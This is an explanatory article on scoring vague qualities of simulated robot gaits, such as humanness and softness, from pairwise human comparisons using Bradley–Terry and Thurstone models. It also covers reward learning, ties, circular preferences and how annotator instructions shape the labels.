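# Measuring Vague Qualities of Agent Behaviour from Pairwise Human Comparisons

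## What people are asked to judge and what the numbers are for

Pairwise comparison measures qualities that have no unit. An observer looks at two things and says which has more of the quality, and a statistical model turns many such answers into scores. Researchers in robotics and machine learning use the method to score behaviour, such as how soft or how human a machine's movement looks, and then to train the machine to move with more or less of that quality.

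A user might want Walker, a simulated two-legged robot often used as a test bed, to walk faster and more like a human. Speed is easy to measure because a short program can compute it from the robot's position, which the simulator tracks at every instant. There is no such formula for humanness. In *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022) attribute this difficulty to tacit knowledge, since people recognise a natural gait but can't fully explain what makes it natural. They cite the hand-written objective for a related simulated figure, which combines quantities such as moving speed and control force. A robot that maximises this objective runs at the specified speed, but unnaturally.

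Asking for a mark out of ten doesn't help much, since one person's seven may be another's five. *Relative Attributes* (Parikh and Grauman, 2011) argues that people find it hard to agree on how strongly a man in a photograph is smiling, but much easier to agree on whether he is smiling more than the woman in the next one. The paper gives this as a reason to expect more consistent answers from comparisons, but how consistent they are for a quality like humanness has to be measured.

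### Learning from comparisons

When the agent is a robot, people compare clips of its behaviour. A clip (called a "trajectory" in the technical papers) is a short recording of the agent's successive states, which people usually watch as a video of a few seconds. The behaviour in each clip comes from a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from what it observes, so changing how the robot walks means changing its policy. An attribute is any nameable quality that a clip can show to a greater or lesser degree, such as speed, stride length or humanness.

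The standard way to turn comparisons into a new policy is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. A programmer normally writes the reward formula, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), learned it from people. Judges watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and said which they preferred, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. The researchers fitted a neural network, the reward model, so that the preferred clips tended to get the higher total reward. They trained the policy to maximise that total while continuing to send clips of its latest behaviour to the judges. After 900 answers, which took less than an hour, a one-legged simulated robot could do a series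 of backflips, for which no reward formula existed.

### Showing more and wanting more

Those judges said which clip they *preferred*. The word "preference" covers both which clip shows more of an attribute and which clip the person wants, and these two questions are better kept separate.

In an example from Guan and colleagues, the clip that shows more of an attribute may not be the one a person wants. The owner of a household robot may want it to walk more softly, with smaller steps, at night when people are asleep. Of two clips, one soft and one brisk, the first is softer at any hour, but the one the owner wants may change with the hour. For some attributes, people hardly ever want a higher level. *AlignDiff* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a system for steering robots by requested attribute levels, includes left–right leg preference among Walker's attributes. A high value means the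 left leg leads and drags the right one after it, a low value means the reverse, and an ordinary walk is in the middle.

Each question has its own kind of magnitude. *Attribute strength* is a number for how strongly a clip shows an attribute relative to other clips. A humanness of 0.9 means that a walk is near the top of the range, not that it is "90 per cent human". *Preference strength* is how much more a person wants one option than another. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a difference in utility, where utility is a number for how much someone values an option. Some studies ask people to rate preference strength directly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants read two chatbot answers and marked which they would rather receive on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". The size of a difference in an attribute does not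 determine how strong the preference is. A user may see a large difference in stride length and not care about it, but strongly prefer a walk without a slight limp.

A "left" or "right" answer gives only a direction, so both magnitudes have to be estimated from the pattern across many answers.

The Bradley–Terry model is the usual formula both for which clip people prefer and for which clip shows more of an attribute. In it, the chance that people pick one clip over another depends only on the difference between the clips' scores. Guan and colleagues keep this formula but assume that the attribute determines the ranking, where earlier work assumed that the user's hidden preference did. The meaning of a score therefore depends on what the annotators were asked, and the instructions sometimes mix the two questions. Dong and colleagues describe their subject as "human preferences", though their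 annotators judged attributes. Their instructions define Walker's stride as the maximum distance between its feet, then tell annotators to mark a clip as weaker if the robot falls, shakes or stands unsteadily. A robot that falls with its legs flung wide has a long stride by this definition, but annotators must still mark it as weaker, so a question about distance includes some judgement of which clip is *better*. A preference question can also be close to an attribute question, as when Christiano and colleagues asked people to prefer clips in which a simulated four-legged robot was standing upright.

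*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from a team overlapping with AlignDiff's, presents a platform for collecting human feedback that stores "comparative feedback" and "attribute feedback" as separate types of label. A comparative label records only which of two clips the annotator prefers, while an attribute label holds a list of answers, one for each attribute.

### A wish as a target

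If the comparisons record only how much of each attribute a clip shows, the user's wish has to enter somewhere else. It enters as a target strength for each attribute. In AlignDiff every strength runs from 0 to 1, and a request has two parts: a list of target strengths and a mask that marks which attributes the user cares about. The agent should then behave so as to make this sum small:

$$\sum_i m_i\,|v_i - s_i|$$

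Here $v_i$ is the target for attribute $i$, $s_i$ is the strength of that attribute in the behaviour, and $m_i$ is 1 if the user cares about the attribute and 0 if not. A user might ask for speed 0.3 and humanness 0.9 and mask out the rest. The mask is necessary because a user who set the speed target to 0 would be asking for the slowest walk, not leaving the speed open.

The idea that people prefer what is closest to a target is older than robot learning. In the psychologist Clyde Coombs's "unfolding" theory of choice, each person has an ideal point and prefers whichever of two options is nearer to it. *Ranking patterns of the unfolding model and arrangements* quotes an assessment that counts this theory, along with Thurstone's law of comparative judgement, among the most important contributions to the psychology of choice. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) revived the model to train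 AI systems on the preferences of people who differ.

Asking people which clip is softer, rather than which they want, lets one set of comparisons serve opposite tastes. Suppose a robot's walk has softness 0.8 in clip A and 0.3 in clip B. A parent with a sleeping baby has a target of 0.9, while a warehouse manager who wants to hear the robot coming has a target of 0.2. Both say A is softer, so their answers reinforce each other when pooled. But the parent wants A, which is 0.1 from the target while B is 0.6 away, and the manager wants B by the same margin. If equal numbers of parents and managers say which clip they want, their pooled answers cancel and the two clips get the same score, so training on that score would not favour either walk.

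This cancelling is a problem outside robotics too. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) notes that people's tastes in chatbot answers can be "completely flipped", and that fitting one Bradley–Terry model treats such differences as noise around a ranking everybody shares. Each person's taste is also hard to work out afterwards. In one large public dataset of chatbot comparisons that the paper cites, about 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. Strength of preference matters as well, because if most users like A slightly more and a minority like B much more, A can win most of the comparisons even though B has the higher average utility.

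Target strengths avoid this cancelling, but the builders have to decide in advance which attributes exist, and a user who dislikes a walk for a reason missing from the list has no way to say so. Chen and colleagues object to designer-chosen axes because, they argue, human preference is more complex than the axes a designer specifies. Their method infers both the axes and each person's ideal point from answers about what the person wants. It needs no list, but the axes have no names, so a new user can't simply ask for "softer" and has to answer some comparisons first. For a robot's gait, where people can name much of what they want changed, the named list seems better to me. Guan and colleagues add that the attributes, once learned, can be reused for any later user. The list's advantage depends on people meaning roughly the same thing by each name. If the parent and the manager disagree about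 which walk *is* softer, their answers cancel again.

### From answers to behaviour

The whole procedure has five steps, and it helps to know what each one hands on.

1. **Compare.** People watch pairs of clips and answer for each attribute. For AlignDiff, 100 crowd workers supplied 4,000 labels for each of three simulated robots, from clips of about three seconds. What goes forward is a table of pairs and answers, with no scores in it yet.

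2. **Fit scores.** A statistical model finds the scores that best account for the answers. The output is a number per attribute for each clip that people compared.

3. **Learn to score new clips.** People can only ever judge a small share of an agent's behaviour, so researchers train a strength model, a neural network that gives an attribute-strength score to any clip. Relative Behavioral Attributes and AlignDiff merge this with the fitting step by training the network directly on the comparisons. Dong and colleagues then ran theirs over the full Walker collection, 3.2 million time steps of movement, and passed on the same recordings with strengths attached.

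4. **Train or steer a policy.** Guan and colleagues use the scores to build a reward that takes the target strengths as an input. Dong and colleagues use them to train a planner that generates movement to match a request. Either way, the result is an agent that accepts targets.

5. **Check.** Someone asks for a level and looks at what the robot does. Dong and colleagues requested three levels of one attribute, shuffled the three videos and had people sort them.

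People judge the behaviour at the first step and, if the researchers arrange it, again at the last. Every step in between relies on the strength model. If that network has learned to give high humanness scores to any walk with an upright torso, the error passes into the scored recordings and then into the policy. Grading the result with the same network will not catch the error, which is why the sorting by people matters.

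### Where the method came from

Parikh and Grauman worked with still images. They defined a relative attribute as the strength of a quality, such as smiling, in one image compared with other images, whereas most computer vision at the time treated an attribute as either present or absent. For each attribute, they learned a ranking function from pairs in which one image had more of the quality or both had about the same. The function could then score images outside the training set.

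*Geppetto* (Desai, Anderson and colleagues, 2019), a design tool for expressive robots, extended pairwise comparison to movement. Crowd workers watched two videos of a robot and said which seemed to show more of a given emotion (happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear or disgust), or that the two were equivalent. A rating system called TrueSkill converted 3,355 comparisons into scores for 670 walking motions of a four-legged robot. *Geppetto* then used regression to predict the scores from eleven settings such as speed, torso angle and foot height. The settings explained half of the variation in happiness scores but only 12 per cent for surprise. The scores were used to guide a person moving sliders, not to train a policy. In a trial with twelve novices, eleven were satisfied with the happy walk they had designed, but only two with the surprised one.

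Guan and colleagues took that further step in 2022, and credit Parikh and Grauman for the concept. They scored clips rather than single images, because one frame can show the size of a step but softness exists only over a stretch of movement. They also had to connect the score to a reward. In their experiments, simulated users reached the behaviour they wanted after about ten rounds of "more of this" or "less of that". The training comparisons were also simulated. For softness, a program compared the robot's moving speed and the landing speed of its feet. The results show that the method works when the answers are consistent, but they are little evidence that it works on a quality that only people can judge.

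AlignDiff provided that test in 2023 by having crowd workers compare humanness directly. Dong and colleagues also criticised the earlier system for needing retraining whenever a user's wishes changed, and built theirs to switch behaviour on request. Researchers have remained interested in asking for a level of a vague quality. *PAMoR* (2026) sets a humanoid robot's emotional style by a point on a circle of emotions. Its user study compares this method with asking in words ("punch happily") and with supplying an example clip to imitate.

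## How comparisons become scores

Suppose 100 people compare two of Walker's walks, and 75 say that walk A looks more human than walk B. To turn this percentage into a score for each walk, a researcher needs an assumption about how people choose between two clips. The usual assumption comes from 1920s psychology.

### Noisy impressions

Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that people can give different answers when they compare the same two things, such as samples of handwriting, on different days. Thurstone concluded that the impression a sample makes varies from viewing to viewing around its most common value, which is the sample's score. In each comparison, the judge has one impression of each sample and picks the sample whose impression has the larger value.

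For clips A and B with scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the two impressions are

$$X_A = s_A + e_A, \qquad X_B = s_B + e_B$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are random errors. The judge picks A whenever $X_A$ is larger than $X_B$, which means whenever $e_B - e_A$ is smaller than the gap $s_A - s_B$. Thurstone gave the errors a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. This was part of the definition of the scale, not a claim about minds: the scale is whatever spacing makes the impressions vary normally. If the errors are independent and have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the chance of picking A is

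$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_A - s_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The full law also includes a correlation between the errors, since a judge in a generous mood may overrate both samples at once.

The simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, gives every sample the same standard deviation and uses it as the unit of measurement. If A wins 75 per cent of its comparisons with B, it scores 0.95 units higher. Thurstone warned against assuming equal standard deviations without an experimental test.

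The formula can be applied to humanness as easily as to weight because it doesn't refer to any physical measurement. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone adds that there is no objective test of whether such a judgement is correct. The 75 per cent is the share of judges who gave the same answer, not the share who got it right.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. One way to reach it is to keep Thurstone's account and change the shape of the noise, a derivation that *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) sets out for reward models. Assume that the difference between the two impressions follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails, centred on the gap $s_A - s_B$. (TrueSkill, the rating system behind *Geppetto*'s scores, keeps the normal curve.) The chance that the difference is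 above zero is then

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}} = \frac{\exp(s_A)}{\exp(s_A) + \exp(s_B)}$$

Dividing the probability that a judge picks A over B by the probability that the judge picks B over A gives the odds of picking A, $\exp(s_A - s_B)$. The gap between two scores is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds that a judge picks the higher-scoring item.

To fit the scores, researchers look for the values that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. In practice they minimise the negative logarithm of that probability, known as the log-likelihood loss or cross-entropy loss:

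$$L = -\sum_k \big[\, y_k \ln P_k + (1 - y_k) \ln (1 - P_k) \,\big]$$

Here $P_k$ is the predicted chance that the first clip wins comparison $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 if the judge chose that clip and 0 if not. When 75 of 100 judges choose A over B, the average loss per answer is 0.69 if the two have equal scores and 0.65 if the gap between their scores predicts a 90 per cent chance that A wins. The loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the gap predicts exactly 75 per cent. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes in general terms how training adjusts the predicted win rates until they match the observed ones.

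With many clips, one score per clip usually can't reproduce the results for every pair, but the best fit does match each clip's total number of wins. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, cite a 1979 result by Fienberg that each competitor's expected number of wins under the fitted model equals its actual number.

### Three walks on one scale

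Suppose that 75 per cent of judges put walk A above walk B for humanness, and 75 per cent put B above a third walk, C. Odds of 75 to 25 are 3 to 1, so each gap in score is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. The gaps add up, so A scores 2.20 above C. That gap corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, so the model predicts that 90 per cent of judges will put A above C. Case V predicts 91 per cent from the same figures, so the choice of bell curve hardly matters here.

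The prediction for A against C doesn't depend on comparing them directly, so that comparison tests the model. Suppose that 100 judges compare each pair and only 60 choose A over C. Chance would almost never produce a shortfall this large. If researchers fit three scores anyway, the best fit puts neighbouring scores about 0.49 apart. The model then predicts 62 per cent for A over B, 62 for B over C and 73 for A over C, where the judges gave 75, 75 and 60, an error of about 13 points on every pair. With only eight judges per pair, splitting six to two, six to two and five to three, a similar mismatch would be very weak evidence against the model.

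The scale still doesn't fit the results even if some clips are harder to judge than others. With independent errors and 75 per cent for both A over B and B over C, Thurstone's formula can't give less than 75 per cent for A over C, whatever the standard deviations. The 60 per cent result is more likely to mean that people used different evidence for different pairs, perhaps posture for one and rhythm for another.

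A figure above 90 per cent is a milder problem. If 97 per cent put A above C, the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, but a single scale could still exist. The result would fit one if people found walk B harder to judge, and their impressions of it varied about 1.7 times as much as their impressions of A and C. That extra variation would pull both comparisons with B closer to 50 per cent without affecting the comparison between A and C.

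### What the numbers mean

Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. The zero point is therefore a convention. Thurstone gave one specimen the score zero, and Butler and Whelan mention another option, which is to make the values of $\exp(s)$ sum to 1. A humanness score of 0 doesn't mean that a walk lacks humanness, and a walk that scores 4 isn't twice as human as one that scores 2.

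The unit of the scale depends on how consistently judges tell the clips apart. A gap of 1 means that 73 per cent of judges choose the higher-scoring clip. If a panel of animators compared A and B and 90 per cent of them chose A, the gap would be 2.20 instead of 1.10, even though the recordings are the same. Scores from separate panels therefore aren't directly comparable.

Scores for different attributes are not directly comparable. If almost everyone can spot a slight change in speed, that change produces a wide gap in scores, while a large change in humanness may produce a narrow one. AlignDiff's request formula adds distances on different attributes, which makes sense only after someone has put them all on a common range, because the comparisons don't supply one.

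Pairwise comparisons don't determine how large a reward should be. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes a system that learned to play video games partly from comparisons of short clips. Because the scale of the learned reward was arbitrary, the researchers regularly normalised it to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. They chose the standard deviation by trial because training was very sensitive to it.

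Even the relative size of two gaps depends on an assumption about how much judges' impressions of each item vary. Thurstone, in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, imagined three samples of handwriting, A, B and C, that become harder to judge as they get better. Judges' impressions of B vary one and a half times as much as those of A, and their impressions of C vary one and a half times as much as those of B. 71 per cent of judges prefer B to A, and 71 per cent prefer C to B. Although the percentages are equal, the distance from B to C is one and a half times the distance from A to B.

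The Bradley–Terry model gives both gaps the same size, 0.90. Comparing A with C wouldn't reveal the mistake either, since Bradley–Terry predicts that 86 per cent will prefer C and Thurstone's unequal version predicts 85. A robot clip that starts smoothly and ends in a shuffle could easily be harder to judge than a uniform one. In that case, the order of the scores is more reliable than their spacing, which matters for a system where users request a strength halfway up the scale.

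### When everybody agrees

If every judge picks A over B, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows. It is 0.049 at a gap of 3, 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite gap fits best. The true gap may still be modest. At a gap of 1.39, each judge has an 80 per cent chance of choosing A, and ten judges would all choose A about one time in nine.

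Butler and Whelan give the exact condition for finite scores, which Ford proved in 1957. Finite scores exist unless the clips can be split into two groups such that one group won every comparison with the other. A single loss by the winning group rules out that split.

The problem is common in large collections, where judges see many pairs only once. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) works through a case with three options whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Judges compare the first with the second 1,000 times, and the first with the third once. Whichever option wins that single comparison gets a fitted score infinitely higher than the other's. The third option has a 27 per cent chance of winning, and a policy trained on the scores would then choose it.

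Scripted labels, which a program computes from the simulator's physical quantities, are an extreme case because the program never contradicts itself. If three walks have a measured softness of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the program gives the same answers as it would if the middle walk had a softness of 0.8. The answers show only the order of the walks, so the spacing has to come from some other part of the procedure.

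The length of training can affect the scores. When a computer adjusts the scores for a single unanimous pair in small fixed steps, the gap between them grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, so it depends on when the researcher stops. Zhu and colleagues note that reward models for chatbots often predict unseen answers worse after one pass through the data, which is a reason to stop early. They instead soften the recorded answers during training by mixing in the model's current predictions. With this method, pairs with many answers still reach the right gap, while a pair with one answer has little effect.

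Regularisation, which means adding a penalty or a little artificial data to keep the scores moderate, has the same side effect. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) perturbs the record of wins by a small amount $\varepsilon$, which guarantees finite scores. In a simple version, if clip A beat clip B ten times out of ten and the analyst credits each clip with an extra half win, the gap between their scores is $\ln(10.5/0.5)$, or 3.0. If the analyst adds a hundredth of a win instead, the gap more than doubles to 6.9, even though the judges' answers are the same.

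*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) observes that ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models push their predicted probabilities towards 1, and adds a penalty to the loss to keep the gaps between scores finite.

Christiano and colleagues changed the formula instead. They assumed a 10 per cent chance that a judge answers at random, reasoning that people still make mistakes even when the difference is extreme. This caps the predicted chance of any answer at 95 per cent, so widening the gap between two scores beyond about 5 barely reduces the loss. A careless answer also adds at most about 3 units of loss, however wide the gap.

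Guan and colleagues used scripted labels and limited each trajectory's total score to between −20 and 20. When they plotted the learned scores against the physical quantities behind the labels, the two rose together, sometimes in a straight line. The network had evidently interpolated sensibly between clips, though the labels didn't require it to. In one failed trial, raising the target for step size from 18.51 to 18.62 did not produce a longer step. Guan and colleagues attribute this to the separate network that turns targets into rewards, since the scores themselves still followed the physical quantity at the extremes. The difference of 0.11 should not be read as a judge's near-even choice (53 per cent to 47), because the program that supplied the labels always gave the same answer for a given pair.

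### Ties

Judges often see no difference between two clips. Christiano and colleagues record this as half a vote for each, and the loss that Guan and colleagues describe allows the same label. With $y_k = 0.5$ the loss is lowest when the scores are equal, so a tie moves the two scores closer together. If one clip has won every other comparison between the two, a tie can also keep the gap in scores from growing without limit, because it gives the weaker clip half a vote.

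Butler and Whelan observe that half votes violate the model's assumption of two possible outcomes, but work well in practice if the aim is only to estimate strengths. However, half votes give the same totals whether ten people see no difference or split five to five. Ten people seeing no difference suggests that the walks look alike, while an even split may mean that the walks look quite different and people disagree about which difference matters.

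Two older extensions make "no difference" an outcome of its own. Rao and Kupper (1967) reasoned that a judge can't perceive a difference smaller than some threshold $\alpha$. The judge picks A only if the impression of A is larger by more than the threshold, which gives

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B - \alpha)}}$$

The chance that B wins is given by the same formula, with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. Davidson (1970) instead made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, $\sqrt{P(A \text{ wins}) \times P(B \text{ wins})}$.

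If both models are set so that two equally human walks tie half the time, a gap of 1.10 gives 50 per cent for A, 40 per cent for a tie and 10 per cent for B under Rao–Kupper, and about 40, 46 and 13 under Davidson. Among judges who choose a winner, Davidson keeps the odds at 3 to 1, as in the Bradley–Terry model, whereas Rao–Kupper raises them to 5 to 1. Davidson's scores therefore keep their usual meaning. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, they also rank the clips in the same order as a points system with two points for a win and one for a tie. Rao–Kupper's advantage is its threshold, which estimates the smallest difference in humanness that people can see. A user gains little from target strengths that are closer together than this threshold.

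Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested whether ties are worth keeping in direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For each sentence in a translation task, they made a near-tie by pairing the two different translations with the closest quality scores. Adding these pairs to the training data lowered performance when the slightly better translation was labelled the winner, but not when the pairs were labelled as ties and used with either of the older models of ties. The result concerns text and machine-scored quality, but forcing a choice between walks that look almost the same would probably cause similar problems.

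A tie can also be impossible to reconcile with other answers. Suppose that 75 per cent of judges put A above B and 90 per cent put A above C, but they split evenly between B and C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two figures imply that B scores 1.10 above C, while the third implies that their scores are equal. A researcher who collected only the pairs A–B and B–C would conclude that B and C are equally human, while one who collected only A–B and A–C would conclude that B is clearly ahead. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) proves that, in general, when the model can't reproduce the choices exactly, the scores depend on which pairs the researchers sampled.

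### Circular answers

Judges may place A above B, B above C, and C above A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because A's score would have to be both higher and lower than C's. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains such cycles as cases where different attributes dominate different comparisons. Judgements of humanness could easily form one. Walk A might have the most natural posture, B the best knee movement and C the steadiest rhythm, and each pair might draw judges' attention to a different feature.

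A circle counts against the model only if it appears in the majority answers and persists as more people answer. A few single answers can form a circle even when the model is exactly right. In the example with 75, 75 and 90 per cent, one judge who answers each of the three questions independently will produce a circle about 11 per cent of the time.

Suppose that 75 per cent of judges favour walk A over walk B, 75 per cent favour B over C and 75 per cent favour C over A. Each walk wins equally often, so the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. Judges see a clear difference in each pair, but the scores are the same as they would be if nobody could tell the walks apart.

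According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Munos and colleagues respond to circular preferences by abandoning scores and treating learning from comparisons as a game between two players. That suits a system that only has to find a good answer, but it is less useful when someone wants to request a humanness of 0.9, which requires a scale. For an attribute such as humanness, a better response is to ask about posture and rhythm separately and see whether the circular preferences disappear.

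### When one scale doesn't fit

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, state when Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce a set of choice probabilities exactly. Each item must have a positive number $h$ such that the odds of A over B equal $h(A)/h(B)$ for every pair in the data. An item's score is then the logarithm of its $h$. The odds around any loop of clips must therefore multiply to 1. In the example that fits, the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives 3 × 3 × 1/9 = 1. If only 60 per cent put A above C, the product is 6, and for the circle of 75 per cent majorities it is 27.

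The paper also describes a way of collecting data that guarantees the model will fit, which is to draw the winners from one distribution and the losers independently from another. An item's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among the winners to its frequency among the losers. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may fail when someone creates the better item by editing the worse one, for example by changing a single feature of a robot's recorded walk. This is a reason to check the fit, which may still be good because independence is sufficient but not necessary. If people's answers follow one Bradley–Terry scale, the model fits them however the researcher chose the pairs.

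Training returns scores even when none fit exactly. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the predicted probabilities from these scores are as close as possible, on average, to the true ones. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They weight each pair by how often it appears in the data, so the scores favour the pairs researchers asked about most. A pair that judges saw 500 times has a hundred times the influence of one they saw five times.

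An experiment with 16 artificial items shows how hard such a failure can be to notice. Pukdee and colleagues started from known scores and added circles to the choice probabilities, so that A beat B, B beat C and C beat A slightly more often than those scores implied. Each item gained as many wins against one rival as it lost against another, so its total stayed the same, and so did the best-fitting scores. With 131,072 answers, the learned scores were close to the same target with or without the circles. But the predicted choice probabilities were wrong by an average of 6.6 percentage points with the circles and 2.8 without them.

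Scores can stabilise as more data is collected even if no single scale exists. To test whether one does, researchers have to compare the predicted and observed percentages of judgments favouring one item over the other in each pair, which requires several judgments of the same pair.

Even when the model is right, a limited number of answers gives imperfect scores. Pukdee and colleagues relate the accuracy of the order to connectivity and to margin, the true gap between two items' scores. Two items come out in the right order if the error in their estimated gap is smaller than the margin. In one test, the researchers kept the items in the same order but spaced their scores evenly, which widened the narrowest gaps. The learned order became more accurate, especially when there were few answers, and the closest pairs improved most.

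Connectivity measures how well the comparisons link the whole collection. If people compare fast walks only with fast walks and slow walks only with slow ones, their answers don't show how far apart the two groups are, and connectivity is zero. If a single pair links the groups, the position of every fast walk relative to every slow one depends on that pair. In the simplest setting, where each item has its own score, four clips have a connectivity of 2.67 by the paper's measure if the comparisons are spread evenly over all six pairs, and 0.78 if they form a chain from the first clip to the last. The paper's upper limit on the squared error of the gaps between scores is inversely proportional to connectivity, so it is about 3.4 times as high for the chain.

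Neither large margins nor high connectivity is enough alone. In the artificial data, low connectivity went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy, and improving it didn't help when the margins were very small. Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward models on four public data sets of comparisons between written responses and tested them all on questions from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on SHP had the smallest margins but the highest connectivity to the test questions, and it was right 78 per cent of the time. Two models trained on safety-related comparisons had larger margins and much lower connectivity, and were right 74 and 75 per cent of the time. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own training data did best, at 82 per cent, but it had the advantage of matching the test. These results support the theory, but with only four data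 sets they don't show how much each factor matters.

A wide margin also has a drawback for attribute scores. Judges almost always put a very soft walk and a very heavy one in the right order, so their answers don't show how far apart the two are. Researchers can estimate that distance from pairs that people sometimes disagree about, though each pair needs more answers. A researcher who wants users to be able to request intermediate strengths therefore needs enough of these closer pairs to link the softest walk to the heaviest.

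## How the comparisons are collected

The formulas that turn answers into scores treat the answers as fixed inputs, but the answers depend on how the question defines the attribute, which replies it allows, which clips are shown together and who the annotators are. Dong and colleagues published their annotator instructions for AlignDiff, so these choices are easy to follow there.

Each of the 100 crowd workers labelled 120 pairs of clips, which gave 4,000 labels for each of the three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, Walker and the three-dimensional Humanoid. A clip lasted 100 time steps, or just over three seconds of video. For every attribute on the robot's list, the worker said which clip showed it more strongly, or that the two were equal. The list has two attributes for Hopper, three for Humanoid and five for Walker, so the 4,000 Walker labels contain 20,000 answers.

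A worker can answer all five Walker questions after watching a pair once, which keeps the cost down. But one answer may influence the next. Someone who has just marked the left walk as faster may be more likely to call it more human too. For *Geppetto*, Desai and colleagues asked about one emotion per comparison, which avoids this problem but requires a separate viewing for each emotion.

### Rules inside the definitions

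Some of Walker's definitions describe things a worker could in principle measure. The faster clip is the one in which the robot gets further to the right. The clip with the higher torso is the one in which the torso's average height is greater, and workers should answer "equal" if they can't tell. But the instructions define humanness as similarity to human movement, which only restates the word. They then repeat the rule for stride, that a clip in which the robot falls or is unsteady is the weaker one.

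The rule about falling settles cases that would otherwise divide the workers, but it also changes what the scores measure. A toddler's unsteady walk is human, yet a robot that reproduced it would lose on humanness. A worker can answer many of the humanness questions by looking only for a stumble, without considering posture or rhythm. Because a fall counts against a clip on both stride and humanness, the two will tend to correlate in the labels even where they are unrelated in the movement. The rule doesn't apply to speed, so a robot that falls forward and lands far to the right can win on speed and lose on the other two.

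The low end of the finished scale is consistent with this rule. When Dong and colleagues set Humanoid's target humanness to 0.1, the robot collapsed and convulsed. A user who asked for low humanness might have wanted a stiff, mechanical walk instead.

The definition of leg preference tells workers to choose "equal" if the robot walks normally on both legs, but this describes one clip, while the question is about two. If one clip shows a normal walk and the other shows the left leg dragging the right leg, the worker should choose the second, but could reasonably follow the instruction and answer "equal".

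The people who later checked AlignDiff's output read a shorter definition of humanness that didn't mention falling, so they answered a slightly different question from the workers whose labels trained the system. Making stability a separate attribute and removing falls from the other definitions would be cleaner.

### Rating one clip or comparing two

Researchers ask for comparisons partly because they expect them to be more consistent than ratings. Wolfert, Girard and colleagues (2021) tested this in *To Rate or Not To Rate*, using videos of a virtual character that gestures while speaking. The gestures came from three versions of one motion-generating model: the full version, one trained without the speech audio and one trained without the text. An earlier study had found that the full version differed slightly in quality from the one without audio and greatly from the one without text.

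Each participant compared and rated the videos in ten pairs. To compare a pair, they chose the video in which the character moved in a more human-like way, or said the two were equal. To rate the videos, they scored each one from 1 ("not at all" human-like) to 5 ("extremely"). Some participants compared first and others rated first. Of the 130 people recruited, 100 passed the attention checks.

Comparisons were more reliable than ratings. The reliability coefficient for the average answer of 12 people was 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings, where 1 means no noise from the choice of judges. Agreement between single answers was low for both methods, at 0.23 for comparisons and 0.14 for ratings, where 0 is chance. About 25 people would have to rate each video to match the reliability of 12 people's comparisons, according to the standard formula for the effect of averaging (Spearman–Brown).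 This figure is rough because the coefficient assumes a continuous scale and a comparison has only three possible answers.

Comparing was also faster, taking 25 seconds per page against 31 for rating. Combined with the difference in reliability, this means that comparisons take about 5 minutes of people's time per pair and ratings about 13. However, some of the time saved may be because participants could play both videos at once on the comparison page but not on the rating page.

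Ratings worked as well as comparisons for finding out which model moved more naturally. Both methods showed a clearly larger gap for the model without text than for the one without audio. They agreed less about individual videos. The rank correlation was 0.44, which means they put roughly 72 per cent of all pairs of videos in the same order. The scoring accounts for some of this mismatch. A video's comparison score recorded only how it did against one other video, so a good video paired with an excellent one scored badly. A Bradley–Terry fit could correct for the quality of the other video, but only if the videos were also compared with others.

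Wolfert and colleagues recommend ratings when researchers need to know whether a movement is any good, since a comparison can have a clear winner even when both clips are poor. They also recommend ratings for testing more than three systems, because the number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 45 for ten systems. This second reason is weaker if a statistical model can estimate the results of pairs that nobody judged. They advise labelling every point on the rating scale and showing people poor and excellent examples first.

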